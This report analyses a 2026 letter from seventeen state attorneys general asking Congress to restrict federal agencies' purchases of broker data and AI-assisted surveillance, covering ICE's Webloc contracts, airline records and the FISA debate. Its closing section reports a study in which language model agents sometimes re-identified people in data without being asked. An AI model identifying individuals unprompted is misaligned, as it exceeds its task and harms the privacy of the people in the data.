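# The March 2026 letter from seventeen state attorneys general on federal AI surveillance

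## What the seventeen attorneys general asked for

On 24 March 2026 the attorneys general of seventeen US states sent Congress a joint letter asking for laws to stop federal agencies from using artificial intelligence, and personal data bought from private companies, for the mass surveillance of Americans. The letter is on the letterhead of the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026). New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez led the group, according to MLex's *State AGs urge Congress to strengthen privacy protections from law enforcement* (2026). Of the other sixteen signers, six are from western states (California, Colorado, Hawai'i, Nevada, Oregon and Washington), three are from the Midwest (Illinois, Michigan and Minnesota), and seven are from states in the east (Connecticut, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Vermont and Virginia).

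A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. Attorneys general represent their states in court and usually enforce state consumer protection law, which is why they investigate companies that trade in personal data. They can sue a federal agency but cannot give it orders.

The letter is addressed to the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of two committees that oversee federal agencies: Rand Paul and Gary Peters of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and James Comer and Robert Garcia of the House oversight committee. Republicans chaired both committees in March 2026.

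The signers did not list their party affiliations. Fifteen won office as Democrats, and Democratic governors appointed the other two, Anne Lopez of Hawai'i and Jennifer Davenport of New Jersey. Attorneys general from both parties have written together about AI on other occasions. In May 2025, a bipartisan group of 40 opposed a ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, as the Washington State Attorney General announced. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress to regulate AI development, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

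### Brokers, warrants and the loophole

A data broker collects or buys personal data, mostly about people who are not its customers, and sells the data or access to it. The companies that first recorded the data, such as phone carriers and websites, also hold much of it. A federal agency generally has to use legal process to force such a company to hand over data.

A warrant is a judge's permission to search, given when there is probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena is a legal demand for records that usually requires less justification than a warrant and no prior approval from a judge. The kind of data determines which one an agency needs.

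Critics use the term "data broker loophole" for an agency's ability to pay brokers for data that it would otherwise need a warrant or other legal process to demand. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaigning group, mentions only warrants when it describes the loophole (EPIC, 2026). Torrez and his co-signers say it also bypasses subpoenas, individualised suspicion (a reason to suspect a particular person) and the public notice that an agency may owe before it collects data. Agencies that buy data maintain that they are following the law.

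### The argument

The attorneys general begin by saying that mass surveillance programmes defy the constitutional provisions that restrain federal power and protect speech, political activity and religion. They do not formally define mass surveillance, but come closest when they describe agencies, or their contractors, compiling and analysing large stores of information about the intimate daily life of every American "without limits, oversight, or accountability".

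Private companies have long known far more about Americans than the government does. The signers say this is because agencies lacked the resources to handle so much data and because the law restricted them. Most of the letter rests on the argument that agencies can get around the legal restrictions by buying data, and that AI tools that can pick individuals out of huge datasets make the volume easier to handle. As evidence, the signers cite federal purchases of airline ticketing records and phone location data, and two AI-assisted tracking systems that Immigration and Customs Enforcement licensed from a company called Penlink.

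Some have defended the purchases on the grounds that the data is pseudonymised, meaning it carries a code in place of a name. The attorneys general reply that re-identification (working out whose record it is) is increasingly easy, "particularly with the sophistication of AI tools".

After discussing the agencies, the attorneys general turn to the companies that sell the data. They argue that most people do not know how much their apps and devices collect, and that companies write privacy policies few can understand. Even opting out can mislead people, because it may not stop other uses of the same data. Congress has so far restricted sales to one class of buyer, through the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, which bars brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to certain foreign countries or to entities those countries own. The attorneys general say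 the same dangers arise when the buyer is American. They cite Duke University researchers who showed in 2023 that anyone could buy private information about serving military personnel for as little as 12 cents a record. They also describe people who have fled domestic violence and use a substitute address under a state confidentiality programme. No nationwide rule requires brokers to leave that address out of their files, and combined with other data it can reveal the general area where a survivor lives.

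These are arguments for regulating brokers whoever their customers are. They do less for the claim that federal agencies in particular should stop buying.

The New Mexico Department of Justice and its partners then turn to existing law. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to publish notices of their databases on individuals and to keep only relevant and necessary data. The act exempts criminal law enforcement from much of this. Legal scholars whom the signers cite say some members of Congress accepted that exemption because they expected a separate law on criminal justice databases, which Congress never passed. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to assess the privacy effects before compiling data on individuals. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's components had bought phone location data without complying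 with that requirement or with the department's own privacy policies.

That finding is strong evidence that the present safeguards are weak. It is also awkward for the signers, because agencies that disregarded existing rules may disregard new ones too. Apart from an order to delete data, the five requests include little about how to enforce them against an agency.

Finally, the signers return to the Constitution, citing Supreme Court decisions to argue that what counts as private changes with what society accepts as reasonable. They call the wholesale collection of data on Americans' movements "simply unreasonable" and ask Congress to act without waiting for a court to agree. Their model is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which extended wiretap law to electronic communications after technology had advanced beyond what that law covered.

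### The five requests

The signers first make a general demand: Congress must stop agencies from buying, building or using systems of mass domestic surveillance "until we have controls in place". They leave open how it should do so. They then ask for legislation that would do five things, "among other things":

1. Prohibit the federal government from buying Americans' sensitive personal data, location information or web browsing history from data brokers. The location information includes data tied to vehicles and to advertising IDs, the codes that phones give to apps so that advertisers can recognise the device.
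2. Require federal law enforcement to get a warrant before it acquires or searches Americans' browsing data, search queries and location information, and before it uses AI to identify the people in a dataset.
3. Ensure that intelligence agencies cannot use loopholes in foreign surveillance law to carry out surveillance at home.
4. Make agencies delete unlawfully collected data about private individuals, along with algorithms that they trained on such data or used with it to make high-stakes decisions.
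5. Regulate data brokers so that their practices become more transparent and consumers gain more control, without preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) of stronger state rules.

The first request has no exception for emergencies, or even for an agency that has a warrant. It also leaves "sensitive personal data" undefined, and much would depend on what that phrase covers. Read together, the first and second requests most likely mean that an agency could no longer buy location data from a broker at all, and would need a warrant to get it from a company that holds it. The second request covers searching as well as acquiring data, so it would also apply to data an agency already has.

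The AI clause in the second request is the most unusual part of the letter. Warrant rules normally apply when the government obtains or searches information, but this clause would also require a warrant for a particular kind of analysis. An agency could lawfully hold pseudonymised records and still need a warrant before using a tool to identify the people in them.

The third request is much vaguer. It probably refers to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which allows collection of foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants, but the signers do not name it. The word "unlawfully" limits the deletion order in the fourth request. The order would not cover data from any purchase that is legal today, or algorithms trained on that data, unless Congress also changes the law on purchases.

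Several signers' offices announced the letter in press releases whose summaries differ from its text in important ways. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Calls on Congress to Stop Government Mass Surveillance* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Close Loophole* (2026) and the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Calls on Congress to Close Loophole* (2026) contain nearly the same list of four reforms, in which the ban covers "data that would otherwise require a warrant to obtain".

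The ban described in the press releases is narrower than the one in the letter. If an agency could demand a business record with a subpoena, the press releases' wording would let it keep buying that record, since no warrant was ever necessary. The letter's wording would forbid the purchase if the record counted as sensitive personal data. The scope of the narrower ban also depends on which kinds of location data require a warrant, which is unsettled. The three offices also left out the warrant for AI identification and the request about preemption, and they mentioned broker regulation in their introductory paragraphs but not in their lists. Where the versions conflict, the letter should take precedence because it is the text the seventeen signed.

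The letter has seventeen signatures, including those of Rob Bonta of California and Kwame Raoul of Illinois, but there has been some confusion about the number. Bonta's office wrote that he acted "alongside a coalition of 17 attorneys general", which could mean eighteen in total. The local news site RiverBender ran *Attorney General Raoul Calls On Congress To Close Loophole* with a line saying that Illinois had joined 17 states.

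### March 2026

The letter arrived during a fight in Congress over renewing Section 702, which was due to expire on 20 April. Members who wanted new limits on surveillance saw the renewal as their chance, because they could add the limits to a bill that many of their colleagues thought necessary.

On 12 March, Senators Ron Wyden and Mike Lee and Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Warren Davidson, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act. The bill would renew Section 702 for four years and, among many other changes, require a warrant to buy Americans' data from brokers, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (2026). The attorneys general name the bill in their opening paragraph and write that its provisions "could begin to align" the law with technology if Congress also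 regulates private data collection and the brokers. Their own proposed ban is stricter than the bill, which would let an agency buy the data with a warrant.

On 18 March Wyden questioned two agency heads at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing. He reminded FBI director Kash Patel that Patel's predecessor had testified in 2023 that, to his knowledge, the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising. Wyden asked whether that was still true and whether Patel would commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied, "We do purchase commercially available information," and said this was consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and had produced valuable intelligence. Wyden took this to mean that the bureau was buying location data. He then asked Lieutenant General James Adams, who heads the Defense Intelligence Agency,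 whether his agency was still buying it. Adams answered twice that the agency's purchases of commercially available information were lawful. Rev's transcript, *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026), includes the exchange.

Six days later the attorneys general told Congress that both men had "confirmed" that their agencies buy location data about Americans for law enforcement purposes. That overstates the testimony. Neither man used the words "location data", and FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on 'data broker loophole' used by FBI* (2026) quotes an FBI spokesperson: "The Director did not state the FBI is purchasing Americans' location data." Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans' phone location data* reported that Adams gave no yes-or-no answer about current purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress in 2021 that it was paying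 another agency to buy phone location data, but it defended this as intelligence work, not law enforcement. Wyden may well be right to infer that the agencies buy location data, since he asked about it and neither witness said no.

The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, defended the purchases at the same hearing. He argued that if anyone else can buy the data, and it helps the FBI find a child molester or a cartel leader, the FBI should buy it. He compared the practice to searching rubbish left at the kerb, in which a person no longer has a privacy interest. In reply, Uren (2026), in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, thought clear policies and strong oversight would be enough for foreign intelligence agencies. He thought the FBI should follow the warrant rule that applies to phone companies' location records, because it works mainly at home and has coercive powers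 over Americans. The attorneys general make a similar distinction in their second and third requests, which would require warrants for law enforcement and set limits on intelligence agencies, but the ban on purchases they seek does not distinguish between the two.

On 19 March a coalition of 133 organisations wrote to the party leaders of both chambers. Two advocacy groups, Demand Progress and the Project On Government Oversight, had assembled the coalition, which included the American Civil Liberties Union, the teachers' union AFT and the Future of Life Institute, according to Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress* (2026). The coalition's letter, Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), urged Congress not to renew Section 702 until it had closed the data broker loophole. Agencies would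 then need a judge's approval to buy information that they would otherwise need a court order to seize. The groups' worry about AI came from a report that the Defense Department was pressing AI companies to permit the analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans.

The groups expected a House vote the following week, which was when the attorneys general sent their letter. The attorneys general never mention the deadline. Congress did not settle the matter by 20 April. It extended Section 702 to 30 April (PBS News, *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*, 2026) and then to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

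### What such a letter can do

The letter is not binding, and its recipients do not have to hold a hearing or a vote. The signers set no deadline for a reply and did not threaten a lawsuit. Attorneys general routinely send joint letters like this one. For example, thirty-six of them signed one opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*.

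The attorneys general can use a letter to present their position and evidence to people who have powers they lack. The chairmen of the two committees can call hearings and press agencies for documents about their purchases, which is useful because so little about those purchases is public. Some of the attorneys general also have experience with broker regulation, since California, Oregon and Vermont already have data broker laws, which a federal law could displace.

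The letter's addressees limit what it could achieve directly. The attorneys general did not write to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which received U.S. Congress' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), or to the party leaders, who have the most control over what reaches a vote. The 133 organisations had written to those leaders five days earlier.

In May 2026 Robert Garcia, one of the four recipients of the March letter, joined lawmakers of both parties in writing to the Defense Department about a danger similar to one the attorneys general had raised. The lawmakers released information confirming that foreign adversaries were using commercial location data to target American service members in war zones, according to the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026). It is unknown whether the March letter influenced Garcia's decision.

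## How personal data is collected, sold and bought by federal agencies

The attorneys general base their case on two kinds of purchased data, airline ticket records and phone locations. The ticket records reached the government through a single company that settles payments between travel agencies and airlines. Phone location data passes through many more companies, few of which outsiders can identify.

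### From a phone to a federal agency

A free weather app that has access to a phone's location probably contains code from other companies, in packages called software development kits (SDKs). App makers use SDKs to add features, study their users, show advertisements or earn money from data. While the app runs, an SDK can send its developer a record of the phone's location. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, lists what such a record typically contains: an advertising ID, the time, the coordinates, the app in use, and details such as the phone's operating system and language. An SDK may be able to read anything the app can, including the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks.

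The location can also leak through advertising. Whenever the app has space for an ad, companies bid for it in an automated auction that takes less than a second. This system, called real-time bidding, sends details about the user to dozens or hundreds of companies so they can decide what to bid. Even the losing bidders receive these details, which can include age, gender, interests and purchases as well as location. Citizen Lab estimates that auctions broadcast the average European's data a few hundred times a day. A surveillance company can buy this data from a broker, or join the auctions and collect it directly.

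A single record reveals little, but its advertising ID makes it valuable. Different apps on the same phone report the same ID, so a broker can join their records into a history of the phone's movements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, disagrees with the advertising industry's long-standing claim that these IDs are anonymous. It has written that they "offer no anonymity in the marketplace", because many businesses link them to names, addresses and phone numbers.

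Brokers combine records on a very large scale. One broker sold auction data to federal customers through defence contractors and claimed to cover more than a billion devices. Another sold to the US military through a different firm and claimed to collect data from 40 million phones. Its code was in 400 apps, including Muslim prayer and family safety apps.

The data has gaps and errors. Apple and, to a much lesser extent, Google have made it harder for apps to get a phone's location, so collectors concentrate on apps that need it to work, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps. Without exact coordinates, a broker may estimate the city from the phone's internet address. People in the industry admit that much of the location data is wrong. Citizen Lab argues that this does not matter for targeted surveillance, even if 90% of the data is flawed, as long as the target's device is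 in it. That seems too strong. Bad records about other people don't hinder an agency following one phone, but when it searches an area for unknown phones, a false coordinate can place a stranger at the scene of a crime.

An agency buys either a copy of the data or a licence to search it on the vendor's system. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), used licences. In a notice, DHS (2024) wrote that CBP staff queried location data "owned and maintained by commercial vendors". A licensed agency may never hold the full database, but it can keep what its searches return. By the time of the notice, in August 2024, CBP had stopped collecting commercial location data but was still using the data it had kept.

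Sellers and buyers both defend the trade by saying that people consented, though someone who shares their location with a weather app has not clearly agreed to share it with a border agency. CBP claimed in 2024 that its vendors' suppliers had verified that people agreed to the sale of their location. Senator Ron Wyden and 71 other Democrats in Congress called this false in a letter of 3 March 2026 (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026), noting that in January 2025 the FTC had finalised an order against Venntel, a broker that supplied both CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), over sales of location data collected without consent.

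### Homeland Security's purchases before 2024

The attorneys general say that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has bought location data from brokers since at least 2017. They took the date from a February 2020 *Wall Street Journal* article, the first public confirmation that federal agencies bought this kind of data. The government's own documents give slightly later dates. DHS says Customs and Border Protection's programme ran from December 2018 to September 2023, and the department's inspector general traced Immigration and Customs Enforcement's purchases back to 2019. Another part of the department could have bought data earlier, so the 2017 date is plausible, but it depends on the newspaper's reporting.

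CBP described the programme as an evaluation in which a small number of users searched the data "in support of its border security mission". But it went beyond evaluation if the EFF, a digital rights group, is right that ICE, CBP and the FBI bought location data from Venntel and used it to identify immigrants who were later arrested.

CBP first acknowledged in 2026 that some of its location data came from advertising auctions. It did so in an internal privacy document, which reporters obtained under freedom of information law and described in 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements*.

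### The Inspector General's audit

In October 2020 Wyden and three other senators asked the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, to investigate CBP's purchases. The resulting audit also covered ICE and the Secret Service. The auditors checked whether the three agencies had followed DHS's privacy policies and the E-Government Act, which require an approved privacy impact assessment before an agency develops or buys certain privacy-sensitive technology. An assessment sets out what data an agency will collect, the risks, and how the agency will limit them.

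DHS OIG (2023) concluded that none of the three had met that requirement or developed adequate policies for the data. According to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, ICE officials had argued that the data was "anonymized" and so did not count as personally identifiable information. If that argument had succeeded, the main privacy safeguard would not have applied to a database of people's movements.

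The auditors also found that one employee had used the data to track coworkers. Employees shared accounts and passwords for the phone-tracking databases, which made it hard to tell who ran a search. Supervisors never asked for or reviewed the logs that might have revealed abuse.

The attorneys general report the main finding accurately, although they date the audit to 23 September 2023 and the official record gives 29 September. The members of Congress went further in March 2026, writing that the three agencies "violated federal law through their warrantless purchase and use of location data". The published finding concerns missing privacy assessments and does not settle whether the agencies needed warrants. DHS OIG did not question any of the money spent.

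The inspector general made eight recommendations, and DHS's record on them is mixed. CBP published a privacy assessment in August 2024, after it had stopped buying commercial location data, and promised a new one before any resumption. A tracker page, *CBP's retrospective commercial telemetry assessment* (2026), lists the recommendation on CBP's assessments as closed in September 2026. The official record does not include the inspector general's reason for closing it.

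ICE has done less. The inspector general's report, *CBP, ICE, and Secret Service Did Not Adhere to Privacy Policies*, recommended that ICE stop using commercial location data until its privacy assessments were complete and approved. ICE said in late 2023 that it had stopped, FedScoop reported at the time, but in September 2025 it bought access to a new location database. The federal government's tracker still lists the recommendation as open. ICE most likely resumed its purchases without first meeting the condition, although the open status could simply mean that paperwork is late.

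The inspector general also asked for a DHS-wide policy on commercial location data. The department set up a working group on commercial data in 2022, before the audit was finished. This recommendation was also open on 9 September 2026, almost three years after the audit, according to *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open* (2026). DHS may have done some policy work that the tracker does not record.

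Congress has struggled to get answers about the new purchases. Wyden's office asked ICE for a briefing in October 2025. ICE agreed to give one on 10 February 2026, then cancelled it the day before without offering another date. The 72 members asked for a second investigation three weeks later. The DHS inspector general had by then announced an audit of how the department secures biometric data and personally identifiable information, as he told Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine in a letter. Judging by its title, the audit is mainly about protecting data the department already holds.

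### ICE, Webloc and Tangles

The database that ICE turned to in September 2025 is part of Webloc, a product of the Nebraska company Penlink. Penlink sells Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, which searches social media and other websites. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies developed both products before it merged with Penlink in 2023.

HigherGov's *Purchase Order 70CMSD25P00000138* (2025), a copy of the federal contract record, confirms that ICE placed the order without competition. The order covers 25 September 2025 to 24 September 2026, and its value rose from $1,972,250 to $2,284,750. Its official description is for "cobweb and tangles licenses" to gather open-source information for criminal investigations. The description does not mention Webloc, so someone reading only the contract record could easily miss that ICE was buying location data. Citizen Lab identified Webloc from a separate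 document connected with the contract.

ICE chose Penlink over its competitors because the company offered essentially an all-in-one tool for searching location data and social media, according to 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations*. The intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), ICE's criminal investigation branch, uses the system to support "investigations into cross-border crimes". Penlink says its customers' work includes finding kidnapped children, fighting human and drug trafficking, and identifying possible terrorist threats.

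The attorneys general call Webloc and Tangles "two of its location tracking systems". That description fits Webloc, but Tangles is mainly a tool for searching what people publish online, though it can extract places from posts and photographs. It is unclear whether Tangles contains any data from brokers. The attorneys general also write that the systems draw on "millions of data points", which greatly understates Webloc's size. An ICE document refers to billions of location signals a day from hundreds of millions of devices.

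The most detailed account of Webloc comes from a 2021 sales proposal to the police of El Salvador, which a research partner passed to Citizen Lab. At the time, the system covered 500 million devices worldwide and received new data every 4 to 24 hours. According to a document from 2023, customers could see data going back three years. A user can draw a boundary on a map and list the phones that were inside it, or find phones that were in two different places within a given period. One screenshot in the proposal showed tracking data for a man in Abu Dhabi whose phone had 141 apps. Some of those apps had supplied 81 sets of GPS coordinates in five days, and Webloc had located him another 110 times using nearby Wi-Fi networks.

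Penlink disputes part of this account. It told Citizen Lab that Webloc contains only locations tied to device identifiers, and no information on age, gender, parenthood or interests. The 2021 documents list all four. Penlink may have removed them since, but Citizen Lab could not check. Penlink also said that its suppliers obtain users' consent through SDKs and filter out sensitive places. Despite considerable effort, Citizen Lab could not identify those suppliers. The 2021 documents do contain Wi-Fi network names, which advertising auctions do not carry, so some of the data very probably came from SDKs then.

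Penlink's account also bears on the letter's claim that DHS has "dropped any pretense" of seeking pseudonymised data for specific, targeted investigations. Webloc's records are still pseudonymised, since they are tied to device codes. The claim is stronger on targeting, because an agency can begin with a place instead of a suspect, and the search will return everyone's phone. The El Salvador proposal also treats finding the person behind a device as the purpose of the system.

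Citizen Lab found federal customers besides ICE. The table lists the purchases of Webloc and related products that Citizen Lab identified, and gives HigherGov's figure for the amount of the most recent one.

| Agency | Period | Cost | Evidence that it included Webloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Intelligence | 2021–2022 | Not stated | Contract document |
| Army Space and Missile Defense Command | 2022–2023 | Part of a larger contract | Contract document |
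| ICE | 2022–2023 | $225,060 | Inferred from a pricing proposal |
| ICE | 2023–2025 | $3.4 million | None; the licences were for Cobwebs and Tangles |
| Bureau of Indian Affairs police | 2023–2025 | Not stated | Inferred; the contract describes Webloc's functions without the name |
| ICE | September 2025–September 2026 | $2,284,750 | Contract document |

Public information on how federal agents use Webloc is scarce, but some local police records are available. Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought Tangles and Webloc for sex trafficking investigations. According to the department's internal report, officers also used the system to investigate burglaries, robberies and the theft of cigarettes worth thousands of dollars, and to monitor protests when presidential and vice-presidential candidates visited. Tucson's experience doesn't prove anything about ICE, but it suggests that an agency's stated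 reason for buying a tool is a poor guide to how its staff will use it.

ICE seems to want more from Penlink. HigherGov's *PenLink* lists an ICE forecast for a follow-on purchase of open-source intelligence software worth between $10 million and $20 million, with an award expected around 1 August 2026. The forecast does not establish that a contract was awarded. On 14 October 2026, three weeks after the previous order was due to end, *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) described Webloc as a tool that Penlink "already sells ICE". The article is mainly about a separate planned contract, to be awarded without competition, for a platform that would hold wiretaps, call records, financial records and more. Investigators get much of that material through legal process, and it is unclear from the notice whether the platform would also take in Webloc's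 purchased data.

### Airline tickets

The Airlines Reporting Corporation (ARC) is a clearing house that handles payments between airlines and travel agencies. Its owners are major US airlines, including American, Delta and United. Through a product called the Travel Intelligence Program, ARC sold government agencies access to the ticket records it processed.

The attorneys general cite 404 Media's *Airlines Sell 5 Billion Plane Ticket Records to the Government* for the size of the database. The five billion figure comes from a contract that also mentions more than 270 airlines and 12,800 travel agencies. Other agencies' documents have smaller numbers. DHS described more than a billion records covering 39 months of past and future travel, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also put the total at more than a billion.

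Agents could search the database by name, credit card number or airline. AirlineGeeks' *Customs and Border Protection Buying Flight Records of U.S. Travelers* (2025), citing *Wired*, explained that the records came from travel agencies, so a passenger who bought a ticket directly from an airline would not appear in them. The database was enormous, but the attorneys general are wrong to write that it gave agencies information about "every person's bookings".

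CBP said it used the records to see the domestic flights of a "person of interest". In an unusual contract clause, ARC asked CBP not to publicly name ARC as the source unless a court order or subpoena required it, The Independent reported. ICE justified buying without competition by saying that no other US company gave law enforcement this level of real-time access to travel data, according to Truthout's *Airlines Collect Passenger Data and Sell It to ICE, Other Federal Agencies*.

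The SEC's purchase of airline data became public only after ARC had stopped selling it. 404 Media's *The SEC Bought Airline Data to Monitor Flights Worldwide* reports that ARC's database included flights between foreign countries, and TechSpot's *SEC bought access to over one billion airline records* reports that it could alert investigators when someone booked a new flight. The purchase is evidence that demand for such data goes well beyond immigration and counterterrorism.

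ARC told its government customers in 2025 that the programme would end that year, and the Office of Senator Ron Wyden gives November 2025 as the closing date. Migrant Insider's *Airlines Will Stop Selling Passenger Data to ICE* links the decision to the discovery that the IRS had searched Americans' flight data without warrants. 404 Media's *Airlines Will Shut Down Program That Sold Your Flights Records to Government* credits 404 Media's own reporting and pressure from lawmakers. The attorneys general give much the same explanation. They are right that the programme closed, but one of the two articles they cite for this dates from February 2020, more than five years earlier.

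No law required ARC to stop, and nothing prevents another company from offering the same service. The Secret Service, a former ARC customer, soon asked companies whether they had, or could build, an "online investigative searching tool" for airline travel information. The data would come from third-party ticket sellers such as Orbitz and Expedia, and would include passengers' names, routes, flight numbers and forms of payment in real time or close to it, according to Mother Jones' *DHS Wants to Build a System to Surveil Americans' Travel Records* (2026).

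The Secret Service probably issued this request shortly before 6 March 2026, the date the attorneys general give. One copy of the notice, U.S. Secret Service's *3rd Party Airline Travel Information* (2026), shows that the 6 March version was an amendment that added questions and answers. Another copy, DHS's *3rd Party Airline Travel Information*, has a deadline of 5 March. The final deadline for replies was 10 March, two weeks before the attorneys general wrote to Congress. A request for information does not commit an agency to anything, and whether the Secret Service went on to buy a tool remains unknown. The attorneys general describe only what the tool would make possible "if acquired or accessed".

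A ban on buying from brokers would not cover all the ways agencies have paid for travel data. In 2016, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the Drug Enforcement Administration was paying at least 19 airline employees for passengers' itineraries, ticket purchases and baggage information, Senator Ron Wyden's office said in 2026.

### The FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency

The attorneys general overstate both the testimony and the Politico article they cite when they claim that the heads of the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency confirmed buying location data. According to the article's headline, the FBI is buying data that "can be used to track people", a description that fits many kinds of data besides location data from phones.

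Like the attorneys general, The Washington Times (2026) claimed too much when it reported that Patel had confirmed purchases of location data collected through online ads.

Past purchases are better documented than present ones. The EFF lists the FBI as a former Venntel customer, and the Defense Intelligence Agency admitted its purchases in 2021. The two directors did not disclose the products, suppliers, prices or amounts involved in 2026 purchases. Patel gave no examples of the valuable intelligence he mentioned, so nobody outside the government can judge how much of it depended on location data or whether the FBI could have obtained it with a warrant.

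### What brokers will sell to anyone

Two of the letter's examples concern the market in general. Neither involves a purchase by a federal agency.

Duke University's 2023 study of data on military personnel also covered their families and veterans, and the information on sale included health, finances and religion, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. The lowest price in the study was 12 cents a record. If academics could buy such records, a foreign intelligence service using a front company might be able to as well. The low price also suggests why buying data appeals to agencies. At 12 cents each, a million records would cost $120,000, about a twentieth of ICE's latest order from Penlink, although bulk prices may differ and the two products are not alike.

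The other example involves audience segments, the labels that advertisers use to choose who sees an ad. A segment might contain people who commute by train or are likely to buy a car. In February 2025 *Wired* reported on segments that customers had uploaded to a large advertising platform for other customers to use. The attorneys general do not name the platform, but the headline of the article they cite identifies it as Google's. Some segments covered people with particular illnesses or money problems. One covered government employees thought to be decision-makers in national security, and another covered people who work for companies registered with the State Department to make and export defence technology.

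An advertiser can aim ads at the people in a segment but does not normally receive their names. The danger is greater when a segment label is attached to a phone's location. Citizen Lab found an example in the 2021 sales proposal for Webloc, where a young man in Hungary was labeled as a regular commuter interested in basketball and luxury goods. A label for national security work could in principle be attached to a phone's location in the same way. There is no public evidence that such a label has reached a federal location database, and Penlink says Webloc no longer contains interest categories.

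### Contracts disclosed later in 2026

Reporters found more federal contracts for personal data after the attorneys general wrote to Congress. In September ICE awarded a contested surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters, the information company that owns the Reuters news agency. The previous contract, signed six years earlier, had been a critical building block of DHS's present surveillance system, according to Wilkinson's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (2026). ICE also planned to pay up to $1 million to renew its deal with Whooster, which supplies data for investigations, according to FedScoop's *ICE investments in data analysis tools continue with renewed Whooster deal*.

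Another ICE contract, worth nearly $10 million, seems to be for records linked to the taxpayer numbers that many undocumented immigrants use to file taxes. 404 Media's *ICE Appears to Be Buying Immigrants' Tax Identifiers from a Data Broker* infers this from procurement records. A court order had barred ICE from obtaining such information, and Wyden said the administration seemed to be trying to get around both the law and the order. If the inference is correct, this is a clearer example of a loophole than most location purchases, because a court had already blocked ICE from getting the data directly.

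ICE's payments to AT&T are more ambiguous. A restricted ICE document describes a plan to buy "raw data and analytical services" from a telecommunications company for many kinds of HSI investigations. AT&T's analysts would turn the data into a usable format. Demand was higher in the 2025 fiscal year, and ICE expected a further significant increase. Bot Mutiny's *ICE Is Paying AT&T Millions for Raw Phone Data and Analysts* (2026) summarises the findings, which 404 Media published on 19 November, and adds that the service apparently continues an older phone-records programme called Hemisphere. Civil liberties experts call that programme mass surveillance. AT&T says it provides information under valid legal orders. If that is true of all the data, ICE is paying for help with records it can legally demand, and the payments do not replace legal process.

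Most of these contracts became public through leaks, freedom of information requests or reporters' searches of procurement notices. The intelligence agencies have begun to disclose slightly more themselves. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates them, published its first report on how they acquire commercial data, including some figures on sensitive data and spending. Federal law enforcement agencies have no equivalent, according to Justin Sherman's *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (2026). Sherman, who was also the first author of the Duke study, wants Congress to make them disclose what they buy and how they use it.

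## What AI tools do with purchased data

The attorneys general argue that AI makes it easier to pick individuals out of purchased data. Ordinary database software can do much of this work without modern AI, by joining records, mapping them and sorting them. Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can read, write and answer questions, mainly replace the human effort each step used to take. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as web search, so it can carry out a long task without a person directing every move.

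The analysis has up to five stages: linking datasets, identifying a device's owner, inferring facts about that person, describing their daily life, and ranking or flagging people. An analyst with a simple question may need only one or two.

### Linking datasets

If a location database and a marketing database both contain a phone's advertising ID, software can match the records automatically. If the marketing database also holds names, the match identifies the phone's owner. A 2021 Navy contract document that Citizen Lab reviewed describes combining Webloc's advertising data with imported "cellular data dumps", which were probably records from phone companies.

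Without a shared code, software has to compare the contents of the records. In a classic example, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method needed neat lists of films and scores. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave language model agents the Netflix task with very few clues per person. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, against 56.0% for an older matching method. In other tests, the agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked. That could complicate the warrant requirement the attorneys general want for AI identification, since an analyst might get a name without requesting one.

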